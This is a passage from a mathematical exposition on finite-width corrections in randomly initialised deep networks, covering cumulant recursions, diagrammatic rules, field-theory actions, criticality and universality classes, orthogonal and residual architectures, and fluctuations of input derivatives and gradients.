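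The activation σ(z) = z² produces a nonzero shift. For this activation g(s) = 3s², so with C_b = 0, C_W = 1/3 and K = 1 the infinite-width variance stays at 1. After two hidden layers the exact average is E[S^(3)] = E[(S^(2))²] = 1 + κ₄^(2), where κ₄^(2) = (105 − 9)/(9n) = 32/(3n). At a width of 100, the variance is almost 11 per cent above its infinite-width value. For tanh the shift is negative, because tanh² is a concave function of z² and fluctuations in S lower its average.

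The same expansion gives the average of any function F of a preactivation. To first order, E[F(z)] is the Gaussian average at variance K + δ, plus ½κ₄ times the second derivative of that average with respect to K. For F(z) = |z| in the second layer of the critical ReLU network, this gives E|z| = √(2K/π) (1 − 5/(8n)). F can have a kink, as |z| does, because the formula differentiates the average with respect to K and never differentiates F itself.

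### Higher cumulants and the order of solution

The 2k-th cumulant of a preactivation is (2k − 1)(2k − 3)⋯1 times the k-th cumulant of S, written κ_2k. If the n terms in S were independent, its k-th cumulant would be of order n^(1−k), as for the coin flips. Hanin's bound on the 2k-th cumulant at fixed depth is also of order n^(1−k), so the dependence between neurons is too weak to change the power of n. The bound requires σ to be smooth or the limiting covariance matrix to be nondegenerate. Its constants depend on the layer, so it does not determine how large the cumulants become in a deep network.

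The powers of n decide which cumulants can influence which. Conditioning on S^(ℓ) again, and expanding in its fluctuations, gives for the sixth cumulant

κ₆^(ℓ+1) = T₃/n² + 3χT′κ₄^(ℓ)/n + 3χ²χ′(κ₄^(ℓ))² + χ³κ₆^(ℓ).

Here T₃ is the third cumulant of C_W σ(z)² for a Gaussian z, and primes denote derivatives with respect to K. Every term is of order 1/n². The eighth cumulant is of order 1/n³, so it cannot appear. Hanin shows that, in general, κ_2k in one layer depends to leading order only on cumulants of the same or lower order in the layer before.

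We can therefore solve the equations in sequence. We start with the kernel recursion, which involves only the kernel and gives us T, χ and their derivatives at every layer. The recursion for κ₄ is then linear with known coefficients. Solving it gives us the source terms for δ and κ₆, and once we have solved for those, we also know the source terms for κ₈. To find κ₄ to order 1/n², we would go back and insert δ and κ₆ into its recursion. The algebra grows quickly, however. Hanin works out the recursions up to the eighth cumulant for one input and knows no efficient way to compute the coefficients for general k.

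It is also easy to get them wrong. Banta and colleagues, who derived the sixth and eighth cumulants independently and for different inputs, report errors in the second version of Hanin's paper. In the text dated January 2023, the third term above has the coefficient −3/2 instead of 3. The z² network shows that 3 is correct. If the second hidden layer is infinitely wide, S^(3) is exactly (S^(2))². For S close to 1, the third cumulant of S² is 8κ₆ + 24κ₄² to leading order. The formula above gives the same result, since χ = χ′ = 2, while the coefficient −3/2 would give −12κ₄² in place of 24κ₄². Both coefficients give the same result for ReLU, where χ′ = 0, so a test on ReLU networks would not reveal the mistake.

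### The same recursions from diagrams

Each line in Dyer and Gur-Ari's diagrams represents a pair of weights. Banta and colleagues average over the weights first, so the lines in their diagrams represent preactivations. Each diagram relates the cumulants of one layer to those of the previous layer, and gives both the coefficient and the power of n for any σ. The rules for a single input are as follows.

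1. Draw the preactivations of layer ℓ + 1 as external lines, in pairs that belong to the same neuron.
2. End each pair at a vertex. The vertex stands for C_W/n times Δ_j, the deviation of σ(z_j)² from its average, where j is a neuron in layer ℓ. Sum over j.
3. Put all the Δ's with the same j into one blob, which stands for a Gaussian average with the infinite-width kernel. Blobs for different neurons can connect only through a cumulant of layer ℓ, drawn as a smaller blob with lines to each of them.
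4. For each line between a blob and a cumulant, differentiate the contents of the blob once with respect to z_j before averaging.
5. Divide by the number of ways to exchange lines without changing the diagram.

In particle physics, an internal line contributes a propagator, which here is the kernel K. The blob and the cumulant at the ends of a line each already contain that factor, so we must divide by K once, which leaves the derivative in rule 4.

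Selecting terms is then a matter of counting. A vertex gives 1/n, a sum over a distinct neuron gives n, and a 2k-th cumulant from the previous layer gives n^(1−k). For κ₄ there are two external pairs, hence two vertices and two possibilities:

- Both vertices refer to the same neuron. There is one sum and one blob, with the value n (C_W/n)² ⟨Δ²⟩ = T/n.
- They refer to different neurons. Two sums cancel the two factors of 1/n, and κ₄^(ℓ) must join the blobs, with two lines to each. Exchanging the lines on either side changes nothing, so the symmetry factor is 1/4, and the value is (C_W²/4) ⟨Δ″⟩² κ₄^(ℓ) = χ² κ₄^(ℓ).

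Their sum is the fourth-cumulant recursion. The four terms in the formula for κ₆ likewise correspond to four kinds of diagram. In one kind, the three vertices share one neuron, and in another they involve two. In the other two kinds they involve three neurons, and either κ₆ or two copies of κ₄ connect the vertices.

Double counting can occur in the kernel correction. Four lines run from κ₄ to a single blob, with a symmetry factor of 1/8, which gives (C_W/8)⟨(σ²)⁗⟩κ₄, the same as ½C_W g″κ₄. Applying Wick's theorem mechanically would also pair two of the four lines with each other. Banta and colleagues exclude those pairings because they are corrections to the propagator, which the term χδ already includes. Keeping them for the critical ReLU network with K = 1 would add 1.5κ₄, or 7.5/n after two hidden layers, to a variance whose exact correction is zero.

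In the full formalism, one probability density describes all the layers. The Gaussian density for layer ℓ + 1 includes the normalising factor (2πS)^(−n/2), which depends on layer ℓ through S. Dropping this factor would reweight layer ℓ by S^(n/2), as if later neurons could influence earlier ones, and the large exponent would disrupt the counting of powers of 1/n. Banta and colleagues represent the factor with auxiliary variables called ghosts, a technique from particle physics. Closed loops of ghosts cancel the corresponding loops of neurons, so a calculation that moves forward through the layers can leave out both.

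### The output as a field

All these methods start from the weights. Halverson, Maiti and Stoner (2020), in *Neural Networks and Quantum Field Theory*, start from the output. They treat f(x) as a random field, that is, a random quantity at every point x of the input space, and write its probability density as exp(−A[f]). A is called the action. At infinite width A is quadratic in f, and at finite width they add a quartic term, λ ∫ f(x)⁴ dx, whose coefficient λ (the coupling) they fit to sampled networks. In their diagrams, four lines meet at a point y of the input space, and the fourth cumulant is

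−24 λ ∫ K(x₁, y) K(x₂, y) K(x₃, y) K(x₄, y) dy

to first order in λ. With biases, K here is only the part of the kernel that comes from the output weights.

At a single input, the link with the layer recursion is simple. For a density proportional to exp(−z²/2K − λz⁴), the fourth cumulant is −24λK⁴ to first order. Setting this equal to 3κ₄ gives λ = −κ₄/(8K⁴). The coupling is negative because κ₄ is a variance and cannot be. Taken literally, such a density grows without limit at large z, so it makes sense only as an expansion in λ. (The fitted values of Halverson and colleagues are positive because their formula for the fit reverses the sign.) Expanding the exponential, and adjusting the quadratic term to keep the variance at K, gives

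p(z) = (Gaussian density) × [1 + (κ₄/8K²)(z⁴/K² − 6z²/K + 3)].

This is the start of the Edgeworth expansion, a classical series that uses cumulants to correct a Gaussian density. The bracket turns negative near z² = 3K once κ₄ exceeds 4K²/3. For ReLU with one hidden layer, this happens at a width of 3, where the approximation clearly fails because it gives a negative probability density. In *Neural Network Field Theories*, Demirtas, Halverson and colleagues extend the expansion to distributions over whole functions. They use diagrams with the cumulants as vertices to derive the action order by order, so one can calculate a coupling instead of fitting it.

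Halverson and colleagues tested the field description on untrained networks with one hidden layer and one-dimensional inputs, using ten million networks for each setting. They compared ReLU, the error function (a smooth step similar to tanh) and a normalised exponential, which they chose because its kernel depends only on the distance between inputs. The fourth and sixth moments approached their Gaussian values as 1/n. The sixth cumulant fell as 1/n² for ReLU and the exponential, but for the error function it was too small to distinguish from sampling noise. The second moment showed no deviation, as expected with one hidden layer.

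They then fitted λ to the fourth moment and predicted the sixth, at width 5 for the error function, 20 for ReLU and 1,000 for the exponential. The exponential still departs from a Gaussian at width 1,000 because the variance of σ² divided by the square of its mean is e⁴ − 1, or about 54, compared with 5 for ReLU. In all three cases the correction brought the prediction close to the measured sixth moment, and for the exponential the match was excellent. This is weaker support for the field theory than it seems, because the first-order change in the sixth moment is a sum of products of a covariance and a fourth cumulant. That follows from the definition of cumulants whatever the action is, so the test mainly confirms that the sixth cumulant is small.

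The choice of inputs also limits what the fits can establish. Halverson and colleagues conjecture that λ is the same at every x when the kernel depends only on the distance between inputs, and they found it nearly constant in all three architectures. But the inputs for the exponential lay between −0.01 and 0.01 and those for the error function between 0.002 and 0.012, so each network's output was almost the same at every input. The ReLU inputs covered a wider range, from 0.2 to 1.2, but a ReLU network with one-dimensional input and no biases satisfies f(x) = x f(1) for every positive x, so a constant λ fits automatically.

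They also fitted λ on one set of inputs and used it to predict the fourth cumulant on another. The average errors were 0.0145 per cent for the exponential, 0.0035 per cent for ReLU and 0.030 per cent for the error function. For the exponential, the typical absolute error was about 0.00003, far below the sampling error of about 0.012 for a fourth moment over ten million networks. This suggests that they used the same random networks for both sets of inputs. If so, the test measures how well the formula interpolates between inputs and gives little evidence of how accurately λ is known.

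Adding a term λ₂x² to the coupling reduced the errors to 0.0144, 0.0013 and 0.0042 per cent. In the ReLU fit, it also changed the constant part from 6.2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁸. Both terms depend on the positive inputs in the same way, through the product x₁x₂x₃x₄, so the data cannot be used to separate them. The constant also depends on a cutoff. Because the ReLU kernel grows with the input, the integral over y diverges, and Halverson and colleagues cut it off at some |y| = Λ. The fitted λ is then proportional to Λ⁻⁵, which leaves the predictions unchanged. By the argument from S, the fourth cumulant at x = 1 is 15/(4n) for their choice of C_W = 1. At a width of 20 and a cutoff of 100, this gives a constant of 6.25 × 10⁻¹¹ without any fitting, in agreement with the fitted value of 6.2 × 10⁻¹¹.

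For a random network with known layers, the recursion is therefore more convenient, because it gives the coefficients directly from σ, C_W and C_b, at any depth and without a cutoff. The field description is useful when the goal is the density. Bayesian inference, for instance, multiplies the density of functions before training by the likelihood of the data, and Yaida converts his cumulants into a quartic action for this purpose. The field description can also describe networks whose internal statistics are unknown, provided that they are close to Gaussian. Demirtas and colleagues point out that it is easy to sample functions from an architecture by drawing weights, but hard to sample them from an action, even though only the action gives their density. They also use the correspondence in the other direction, to design networks with a chosen action, and consider small parameters other than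 1/n, such as a slight dependence between weights, which keeps even an infinitely wide network non-Gaussian.

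## How the corrections grow with depth

Each layer multiplies the fluctuations it receives by a susceptibility, so if that factor differs from one, the effect compounds with depth. In a ReLU network with C_b = 0, for example, each layer multiplies the infinite-width variance by C_W/2. With C_W = 1.9, a hundred layers shrink the variance to 0.6 per cent of its starting value, and with C_W = 2.1 they enlarge it about 130 times. Corrections in powers of 1/n are of little use when the infinite-width variance changes this much. One therefore chooses C_W and C_b at infinite width before calculating the finite-width corrections.

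### Choosing C_W and C_b

A network is critical, in the definition that Hanin takes over from his work with Roberts and Yaida, if some variance K* satisfies three conditions:

K* = C_b + C_W ⟨σ²⟩

χ_∥ = (C_W/2) ⟨(σ²)″⟩ = 1

χ_⊥ = C_W ⟨(σ′)²⟩ = 1.

The Gaussian averages here use the variance K*. The first condition makes K* a fixed point, so an input that starts with this variance keeps it at every depth. The second condition prevents a small change in the variance from growing or shrinking exponentially with depth. Its χ_∥ is the susceptibility written χ in the recursions for κ₄ and κ₆. The third condition prevents exponential growth or shrinkage of the distance between two nearby inputs of equal variance. If u and v are their preactivations, then σ(u) − σ(v) is close to σ′(u)(u − v), so a layer multiplies the average of (u − v)² by χ_⊥.

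A fixed point of the variance does not guarantee criticality. For tanh with C_b = 0 and C_W above 1, the variance settles at a positive value, but χ_⊥ exceeds 1 there, so the network drives nearly identical inputs apart. With C_W below 1, the variance decays exponentially to zero. The boundary between these regimes, C_W = 1, is the "edge of chaos", another name for criticality.

To find the critical settings, expand (σ²)″ = 2(σ′)² + 2σσ″, which gives

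χ_∥ = χ_⊥ + C_W ⟨σσ″⟩.

Both susceptibilities can equal one only if ⟨σσ″⟩ = 0. For tanh, σσ″ is negative everywhere except at z = 0, so the only possible fixed point is K* = 0, which requires C_b = 0 and C_W = 1/σ′(0)² = 1. For ReLU, σσ″ vanishes and both susceptibilities equal C_W/2, so the critical setting is C_b = 0 and C_W = 2, where every K* is a fixed point.

Some activation functions have no critical setting. For σ(z) = z², χ_∥ is 6C_W K and χ_⊥ is 4C_W K, so they differ at every positive K, and both vanish at K = 0. Roberts and Yaida also put the sigmoid and softplus functions in this group.

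### Universality classes

Critical networks with different activation functions often behave alike at large depth, and physicists call such a family a universality class. Two classes are well understood, although Hanin notes that nobody has yet found the right general definition of the term for neural networks.

The scale-invariant class contains the linear function, ReLU and other functions made of two straight lines that meet at zero. The variance of a single input stays constant with depth, but two different inputs slowly become indistinguishable unless the function is linear. When the angle θ between two ReLU inputs is small, each step of the kernel recursion turns it into θ − θ²/(3π). The angle therefore falls as 3π/ℓ at large depth ℓ, and the correlation approaches 1 with a gap of 9π²/(2ℓ²). Hanin gives the same power of ℓ but a coefficient of 2/(3π), which is about 0.2, while the coefficient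 from the recursion is about 44.

The K* = 0 class contains tanh, the sine and similar smooth odd functions. For tanh at C_W = 1, expanding the recursion for small K gives

K^(ℓ+1) = K^(ℓ) − 2(K^(ℓ))² + …,

so 1/K grows by about 2 per layer and K^(ℓ) is close to 1/(2ℓ) at large depth, whatever the length of the input. The sine gives 1/ℓ. The squared distance between two inputs shrinks at the same rate as the variance, so their correlation hardly changes. Two uncorrelated inputs stay uncorrelated at every depth, because tanh is odd.

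Roberts and Yaida also describe "half-stable" classes, which include GELU and SWISH. In these classes, the variance returns to its fixed point if it starts on one side and drifts away if it starts on the other.

### Each layer adds a term of order 1/n

At criticality in the scale-invariant class, the fourth-cumulant recursion has constant coefficients and χ_∥ = 1. Each hidden layer then adds the same amount T/n, with T = 2K² for the linear network and 5K² for ReLU. At the output of a network with L hidden layers,

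κ₄ = 2K² L/n (linear), κ₄ = 5K² L/n (ReLU).

For tanh, K itself changes with depth, so it is easier to follow the ratio r = κ₄/K². Near zero tanh is almost linear and T is close to 2K², while χ_∥ is close to 1 − 4K. Inserting K = 1/(2ℓ) gives

r^(ℓ+1) = (1 − 2/ℓ) r^(ℓ) + 2/n,

with the solution r = (2/3)ℓ/n. Each layer adds as much relative randomness as a linear layer would. However, tanh shrinks large signals more than small ones, which pulls unusual networks back towards the average and removes two thirds of the growth.

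In all three cases the total depends on the depth-to-width ratio L/n because the networks are critical. If χ_∥ is below one at the fixed point, κ₄ levels off at T/[n(1 − χ_∥²)]. If χ_∥ is above one, κ₄ grows exponentially with depth. The z² network with K = 1 and C_W = 1/3 has χ_∥ = 2 and T = 32/3, so κ₄ roughly quadruples at each layer. After ten hidden layers its first-order value is about 3.7 million divided by n, which is not small at any realistic width.

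### Comparison with exact results

The exact ReLU calculation for two hidden layers extends to any depth, and the linear network allows the same one. For a single input at criticality, each layer multiplies E[S²] by exactly 1 + 2/n (linear) or 1 + 5/n (ReLU), so the fourth moment of the output, 3E[S²], is

E[f⁴] = 3K² (1 + 2/n)^L (linear), E[f⁴] = 3K² (1 + 5/n)^L (ReLU).

The linear formula agrees with the earlier count of pairings for L = 1 and L = 2. To first order, the two moments are 3K²(1 + 2L/n) and 3K²(1 + 5L/n). The values at a width of 100 are as follows:

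| Network | L | E[f⁴]/K², exact | E[f⁴]/K², first order | κ₄/K², exact | κ₄/K², first order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 10 | 3.66 | 3.60 | 0.219 | 0.2 |
| ReLU | 10 | 4.89 | 4.50 | 0.629 | 0.5 |
| Linear | 100 | 21.7 | 9 | 6.24 | 2 |
| ReLU | 100 | 395 | 18 | 130.5 | 5 |

With ten layers, the first-order term gives 91 per cent of κ₄ for the linear network and 80 per cent for ReLU. With a hundred layers, it gives 32 per cent and 4 per cent. The approximation worsens with depth because, for ReLU, (1 + 5/n)^L is close to e^(5L/n), and a linear approximation to an exponential is accurate only while the exponent is small. This exponent reaches 1 at L/n = 0.2, so the first-order approximation can become inaccurate while the network is still much wider than it is deep.

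*Para-Gaussian Approximations of Random Deep Neural Networks* (Nica and Ortmann, 2026) compares the recursion with simulated networks of up to 32 layers, at width 32 for linear networks and 64 for ReLU. The recursion was accurate while L/n was small but too low once L/n was of order one. Even at L/n = 0.5, the deepest ReLU setting, the first-order value of κ₄ is 2.5K², while the exact value is 10.1K².

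They also solved the linear network exactly for several inputs, and the solution contains an effect that first order misses completely. For two orthogonal inputs, the first-order covariance between S(x₁, x₁) and S(x₂, x₂) is zero. The exact covariance, with both variances equal to 1, is

⅓ [(1 + 2/n)^L + 2(1 − 1/n)^L − 3],

which starts at L(L − 1)/n². At n = L = 32 it equals 1.56. A first-order result of zero thus does not mean that a quantity is negligible in a deep network.

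### Higher cumulants and Hanin's conjecture

Hanin solved the recursions for the fourth, sixth and eighth cumulants in the K* = 0 class. To leading order in 1/n and at large depth, he found

κ_2k/K^k = C_2k (L/n)^(k−1), for k = 2, 3, 4,

where the constants C_2k do not depend on which function in the class one uses. Each further cumulant is smaller by a factor of 1/n at fixed depth, but it also grows faster with depth by a factor of L. The hierarchy that makes the equations solvable in sequence therefore weakens as L approaches n.

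His value C₄ = 2/3 agrees with the calculation above. His values C₆ = 28/15 and C₈ = 8756/315 do not survive a check, because they inherit errors in the higher recursions. With the corrected coefficient of 3 in the κ₆ recursion, K = 1/(2ℓ) and κ₄ = (2/3)K²ℓ/n, the ratio r₆ = κ₆/K³ obeys

r₆^(ℓ+1) = (1 − 3/ℓ) r₆^(ℓ) + (8 − 8/3) ℓ/n²,

up to terms that matter less at large depth. The solution is (16/15)(ℓ/n)². The erroneous coefficient −3/2 would turn −8/3 into +4/3 and give exactly 28/15. The same calculation for the eighth cumulant gives 96/35, or about 2.7, where Hanin has 27.8. The powers of L/n are not affected.

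In the scale-invariant class, the cumulants follow from writing S as a product of independent factors. The coefficients of (L/n)^(k−1) are then:

| Activation | κ₄/K² | κ₆/K³ | κ₈/K⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 | 12 | 128 |
| ReLU | 5 | 75 | 2,000 |
| tanh | 2/3 | 16/15 | 96/35 |

At L/n = 0.1, the leading terms of the cumulants for tanh, from lowest to highest order, are 0.067, 0.011 and 0.003, so they decrease as the expansion requires. For ReLU they are 0.5, 0.75 and 2, so the higher cumulants are already larger. A tanh network can be several times deeper than a ReLU network of the same width before the first-order approximation fails.

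Hanin conjectures that this pattern is general. For every critical network and every k, κ_2k/K^k should be a constant times (L/n)^(k−1) when L/n is small. He also expects the distribution of a preactivation at one input to converge when L and n go to infinity together with L/n → ξ, to a limit that depends only on ξ and σ. For scale-invariant functions this second part is known. With ReLU, the limit is

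√K Z₁ exp(−5ξ/4 + √(5ξ/4) Z₂),

where Z₁ and Z₂ are independent standard Gaussians. The output stays Gaussian given its variance, but the variance is the exponential of a Gaussian, and it fluctuates more the deeper the network is relative to its width. Even for ReLU, a limit for the whole function would require rescaling distances between inputs, since otherwise their correlations all tend to 1. Celli describes the joint limit of depth and width as still largely open.

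### One condition for all cumulants

Banta and colleagues used their diagrams to show why tuning only two numbers can make a network critical in all of its infinitely many cumulants. A cumulant of order 2k in one layer reaches the next through k separate blobs, and each blob contributes one factor of susceptibility. For a single input, a small change in κ_2k is therefore multiplied by χ_∥^k, which gives the factors χ² and χ³ in the recursions for κ₄ and κ₆. When χ_∥ is one, this multiplier is one for every k.

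For several inputs, the susceptibility becomes a table that relates changes in the kernel at one pair of inputs to changes at another pair. Banta and colleagues show that in both the scale-invariant and K* = 0 classes, the three criticality conditions make this table the identity at the fixed point. So if a network is critical at infinite width, none of its higher preactivation cumulants grows or decays exponentially with depth, for any set of inputs near the fixed point. The remaining depth dependence is a power law, as in Hanin's results. The argument holds at leading order in 1/n for untrained networks. It does not settle the dispute over whether finite width changes the critical C_W.

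### Orthogonal weights

Independent Gaussian weights randomly change the length of a signal slightly at every layer, and these changes accumulate. An orthogonal weight matrix with C_W = 1 only rotates or reflects its input, so it preserves length exactly. *Feature Learning and Generalization in Deep Networks with Orthogonal Weights* (Day, Kahn and Roberts, 2023) calculates how this affects the growth of κ₄. The kernel recursion and the critical settings are the same for orthogonal and Gaussian weights, because the two differ only at order 1/n.

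In a linear orthogonal network with input and hidden layers of equal width, the preactivations of a layer are a random point on a sphere of fixed radius. If one neuron is large, the others must be slightly smaller, and the covariance of their squares is κ₄ = −2K²/(n + 2) at every depth. (A negative κ₄ is possible here because the neurons of a layer share the orthogonality constraint, so κ₄ is no longer the variance of S.)

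For a general activation function, orthogonality changes one number in the recursion. The new randomness per layer becomes

T = C_W² (⟨σ⁴⟩ − 3⟨σ²⟩²),

with a 3 where Gaussian weights give a 1. For ReLU this reduces T from 5K² to 3K², so κ₄ still grows in proportion to L/n, only more slowly. For tanh the terms of order K² cancel and leave T = −8K³. Since K is about 1/(2ℓ), the equation for the ratio is now

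r^(ℓ+1) = (1 − 2/ℓ) r^(ℓ) − 4/(ℓn),

and its solution is r = −2/n, with no growth at all. The result relies on the fixed point at zero, where tanh becomes effectively linear.

Day and colleagues confirmed these predictions with 1,000 networks of width 100 and ten hidden layers. The agreement was excellent at small depth, but deviations of order (ℓ/n)² appeared in deeper layers and were largest for ReLU. When they made only the first layer Gaussian, κ₄ in the tanh network started at zero and still moved towards −2K²/n, so the value it approaches does not depend on where it starts.

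The evidence for the NTK is numerical. In tanh networks of width 20 with 30 hidden layers, Gaussian weights made the fluctuations of the NTK and related quantities grow exponentially once the depth passed the width, while with orthogonal weights the fluctuations levelled off at a depth of about 20. After training on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the two kinds of network performed almost identically when the depth-to-width ratio L/n was small, and the orthogonal ones did better when it was near one.

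### Residual connections

A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output. In a simple version, z^(ℓ+1) = γz^(ℓ) + Wσ(z^(ℓ)), where γ sets the strength of the direct path. In the linear case without biases, each layer multiplies the variance by γ² + C_W. The network is critical whenever this sum is 1, so the residual connection allows a range of critical settings.

The growth of fluctuations depends on which of them one chooses. Let q be the mean square of a layer's preactivations. The squared length of Wz contributes 2C_W²/n to the relative variance of q in the next layer, and the cross term between z and Wz contributes 4γ²C_W/n. With γ² = 1 − C_W, the total is

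2C_W(2 − C_W)/n per layer.

Setting C_W = 1 removes the direct path and recovers 2/n. Any other fixed value still gives growth proportional to L/n. But if C_W is of order 1/L, each layer adds only about 4C_W/n, so the total is of order 1/n at any depth. With n = L = 100 and an ordinary first layer, κ₄/K² at the output is 6.24 without residual connections, 3.45 for C_W = 0.5 and 0.06 for C_W = 0.01.

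Practical residual networks usually contain LayerNorm, which rescales a layer's signals to order one. Day and colleagues point out that combining residual connections with LayerNorm guarantees a critical initialisation without tuning.

### The size of the truncation error

If the corrections at order 1/n^k grow as L^k, the series is effectively an expansion in L/n, and stopping after the first correction leaves an error of order (L/n)². Ratios between 0.01 and 0.1 are common in practice, which would put the error between 0.0001 and 0.01. Roberts and Yaida think networks work best in this small but nonzero range, because learning features requires some dependence between neurons, but too much makes networks vary widely from one random initialization to another. *Criticality analysis of nuclear binding energy neural networks* (2025) applies the same prescription to nuclear physics, tuning C_W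 and C_b to criticality and keeping the width much larger than the depth.

The estimate omits the coefficient of (L/n)². For the ReLU network, expanding the exponential gives an error in κ₄/K² of about 12.5(L/n)². For the linear network, the coefficient is 2. At L/n = 0.01, the ReLU error is 0.001, compared with a first-order term of 0.05. At L/n = 0.1, the actual ReLU error in the table is 0.13, which is thirteen times (L/n)² and a fifth of κ₄.

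The estimate also assumes that the network is critical, since otherwise exponential factors can replace the powers of L. And it applies to one chosen quantity at a time. At fixed depth, Nica and Ortmann prove that adding the fourth-cumulant correction to the Gaussian density reduces the error in the probability of any event from order 1/n to order 1/n². High moments are much less forgiving, because rare networks with very large outputs dominate them. In Roberts and Yaida's exact solution for the linear network, each hidden layer multiplies the moment of order 2m by

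(1 + 2/n)(1 + 4/n)⋯(1 + (2m − 2)/n),

so the first-order correction is m(m − 1)L/n. For the fourth moment at n = 100 and L = 10, this is 0.2. For the twentieth moment it is 9, and first order predicts ten times the Gaussian value when the exact factor is about 4,800.

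## How the output depends on the input

The cumulants at a single input describe how much the output varies between random networks, but not how the output of one network changes with x, for instance whether it changes gradually or oscillates. To study this, one can compare the outputs at two inputs or take derivatives of the output with respect to x (input derivatives). At infinite width both follow from the kernel.

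### How different inputs become similar

Take two inputs whose preactivations both have the fixed-point variance K*, and let ρ be their correlation. Dividing the kernel recursion by K* gives a map from the correlation in one layer to the correlation in the next:

ρ^(ℓ+1) = [C_b + C_W ⟨σ(u)σ(v)⟩] / K*,

where u and v are Gaussian variables with variance K* and correlation ρ^(ℓ). Identical inputs stay identical, so ρ = 1 is a fixed point. The slope of the map there is χ₁ = C_W⟨(σ′)²⟩, which is the susceptibility χ_⊥ of the criticality conditions. Its second derivative there is K*χ₂, with χ₂ = C_W⟨(σ″)²⟩. For a small difference ε = 1 − ρ, this gives

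ε^(ℓ+1) = χ₁ε^(ℓ) − κ(ε^(ℓ))², with κ = K*χ₂/2.

(This κ has no subscript and is a rate, not a cumulant.) The mean squared difference between the two preactivations is 2K*ε, so ε measures a squared distance.

When χ₁ = 1, only the second term changes ε, and it does so slowly. The inverse 1/ε then grows by about κ per layer. This gives the compression law that Caesar (2026), in *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks*, uses for smooth activation functions:

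ε_L = ε₀/(1 + κε₀L).

Once κε₀L is large, ε_L is close to 1/(κL) whatever ε₀ was.

For a numerical example we need a tanh network with K* above zero. The full definition of criticality excludes this, because it also requires χ_∥ = 1. Studies of two inputs often impose only χ₁ = 1, which leaves a line of settings, one for each K*. For tanh, χ_∥ is below one on this line, so the variance returns to K* after a disturbance. Singh and Singh (2026), in *Critical initialization destabilizes higher input derivatives in wide scalar-input networks*, use the point C_b = 0.05 and C_W = 1.761, where K* = 0.570 and χ₂ = 0.569. This gives κ = 0.162 and the following values of ε:

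| ε at the start | L = 10 | L = 100 | L = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.276 | 0.055 | 0.0061 |
| 0.1 | 0.086 | 0.038 | 0.0058 |
| 0.01 | 0.0098 | 0.0086 | 0.0038 |

The first pair starts 50 times as far apart as the last, in squared distance. After 1,000 layers the ratio is only 1.6. (The law assumes small ε, so the top row is approximate. The full map gives about 0.059 instead of 0.055 after 100 layers.)

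At C_W = 1 and C_b = 0, where K falls as 1/(2ℓ), each layer of a tanh network changes ε by an amount proportional to K², and so to 1/ℓ². The sum of these changes over all layers is finite, so different pairs stay distinguishable at any depth. In a critical ReLU network, ε falls faster because the kink in the ReLU replaces ε² with ε^(3/2) in the map. After 100 layers, ε is about 0.004, compared with 1/(κL) = 0.06 in the tanh example.

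Caesar also measured when compression starts to destroy information. He sent 128 pairs of inputs, with ε₀ between 0.001 and 1, through the same finite tanh network and estimated how much information the final ε contains about the initial one. At small K* this amount was the same as for a linear network of equal width. It began to fall when κL reached about 2, where the ratio between the largest and the smallest ε has shrunk by a factor of e. At the setting in the table, this happens after about twelve layers. ReLU networks transmitted 1.3 to 4.6 times fewer bits than tanh networks on the line χ₁ = 1. The estimate treats the scatter between pairs as Gaussian noise, so the bit counts are only indicative.

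### Why the derivatives are Gaussian too

A derivative is the limit of [f(x + h) − f(x)]/h as h goes to zero. For any fixed h, this is a linear combination of two outputs, so at infinite width it is jointly Gaussian with the outputs themselves. If the limits of small h and large n can change places, the derivatives are Gaussian as well, and their covariances are derivatives of the kernel:

E[f′(x)f′(x′)] = ∂²K(x, x′)/∂x∂x′.

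Hanin proved that the infinite-width limit and the derivative with respect to the input can be taken in either order if the activation function σ is r times differentiable and its r-th derivative grows no faster than a polynomial. The network and all its input derivatives up to order r then converge jointly to a Gaussian process. Skewness and excess kurtosis are both zero for a Gaussian, and Singh and Singh found that they were below 0.01 for the first three derivatives in networks of width 65,536.

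The argument for the powers of 1/n also carries over. Differentiating the output with respect to x changes what multiplies each output weight but leaves the expression linear in those weights. With the hidden layers held fixed, the output and all its derivatives are therefore exactly Gaussian at any width. Their covariances are averages over neurons, such as

(C_W/n) Σ_j [∂σ(z_j)/∂x]²,

and they fluctuate between networks for the same reason as S does. The k-th cumulant of such averages is of order n^(1−k), however many derivatives they contain. This is why Hanin's estimates cover derivatives of any order that the smoothness of σ allows. The order of the derivative affects only the constant in front of the power of n. But the depth also enters through this constant, and to find out how, one has to solve a recursion for each kind of derivative.

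### Exploding and vanishing gradients

Hanin solved these recursions for first derivatives in the K* = 0 class, which contains tanh at C_W = 1 and C_b = 0. Let G₁ be the variance of ∂f/∂x₁ with the hidden layers held fixed, and G₂ the same for a second input coordinate. G₁ plays the same role for the slope as S does for the output. Its average falls as 1/L, in step with that of S. To leading order at large depth, the relative fluctuations are

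Var(G₁)/E[G₁]² = (8/3) L/n

Cov(G₁, G₂)/(E[G₁]E[G₂]) = (2/3) L/n

Cov(G₁, S)/(E[G₁]E[S]) = −(1/3) L/n.

The relative variance of G₁ is (8/3)L/n, four times that of S, because tanh pulls an unusual S back towards the average but does not correct an unusual slope in the same way. Each layer adds 2/n to the relative variance of G₁, as in a linear network. Networks with large signals also lose more slope at each layer, because their signals lie on flatter parts of tanh. This makes the covariance between G₁ and S negative and raises the coefficient of L/n from 2 to 8/3.

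By Wick's theorem, the squared derivative (∂f/∂x₁)² of a single output has relative variance 2 + 8L/n. Hanin gives this relative variance as 8L/(3n), but that is the relative variance of G₁. For ReLU, the relative variance of G₁ is (1 + 5/n)^L − 1, the same as that of S.

These fluctuations matter for training because of the exploding and vanishing gradient problem. Gradient descent changes each parameter by the learning rate times the derivative of the loss with respect to that parameter. For a weight in the first layer, this derivative contains a product of matrices, one for each later layer. Its mean square changes by a factor of χ₁ per layer. Criticality removes this exponential trend but not the fluctuations.

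Hanin studies a version of the problem that concerns the weights of the first layer. In a given network, let M be the mean of the squared output gradients over these weights, and V their variance over the same weights. For critical networks in the K* = 0 class he proves that

E[V]/E[M]² = C [1 + (8/3) L/n + …],

where C depends on σ and the input but not on the depth. If the squared gradients in one layer differ widely, a single learning rate is too small for some weights and too large for others. He therefore concludes that this form of the problem occurs if and only if L/n is large.

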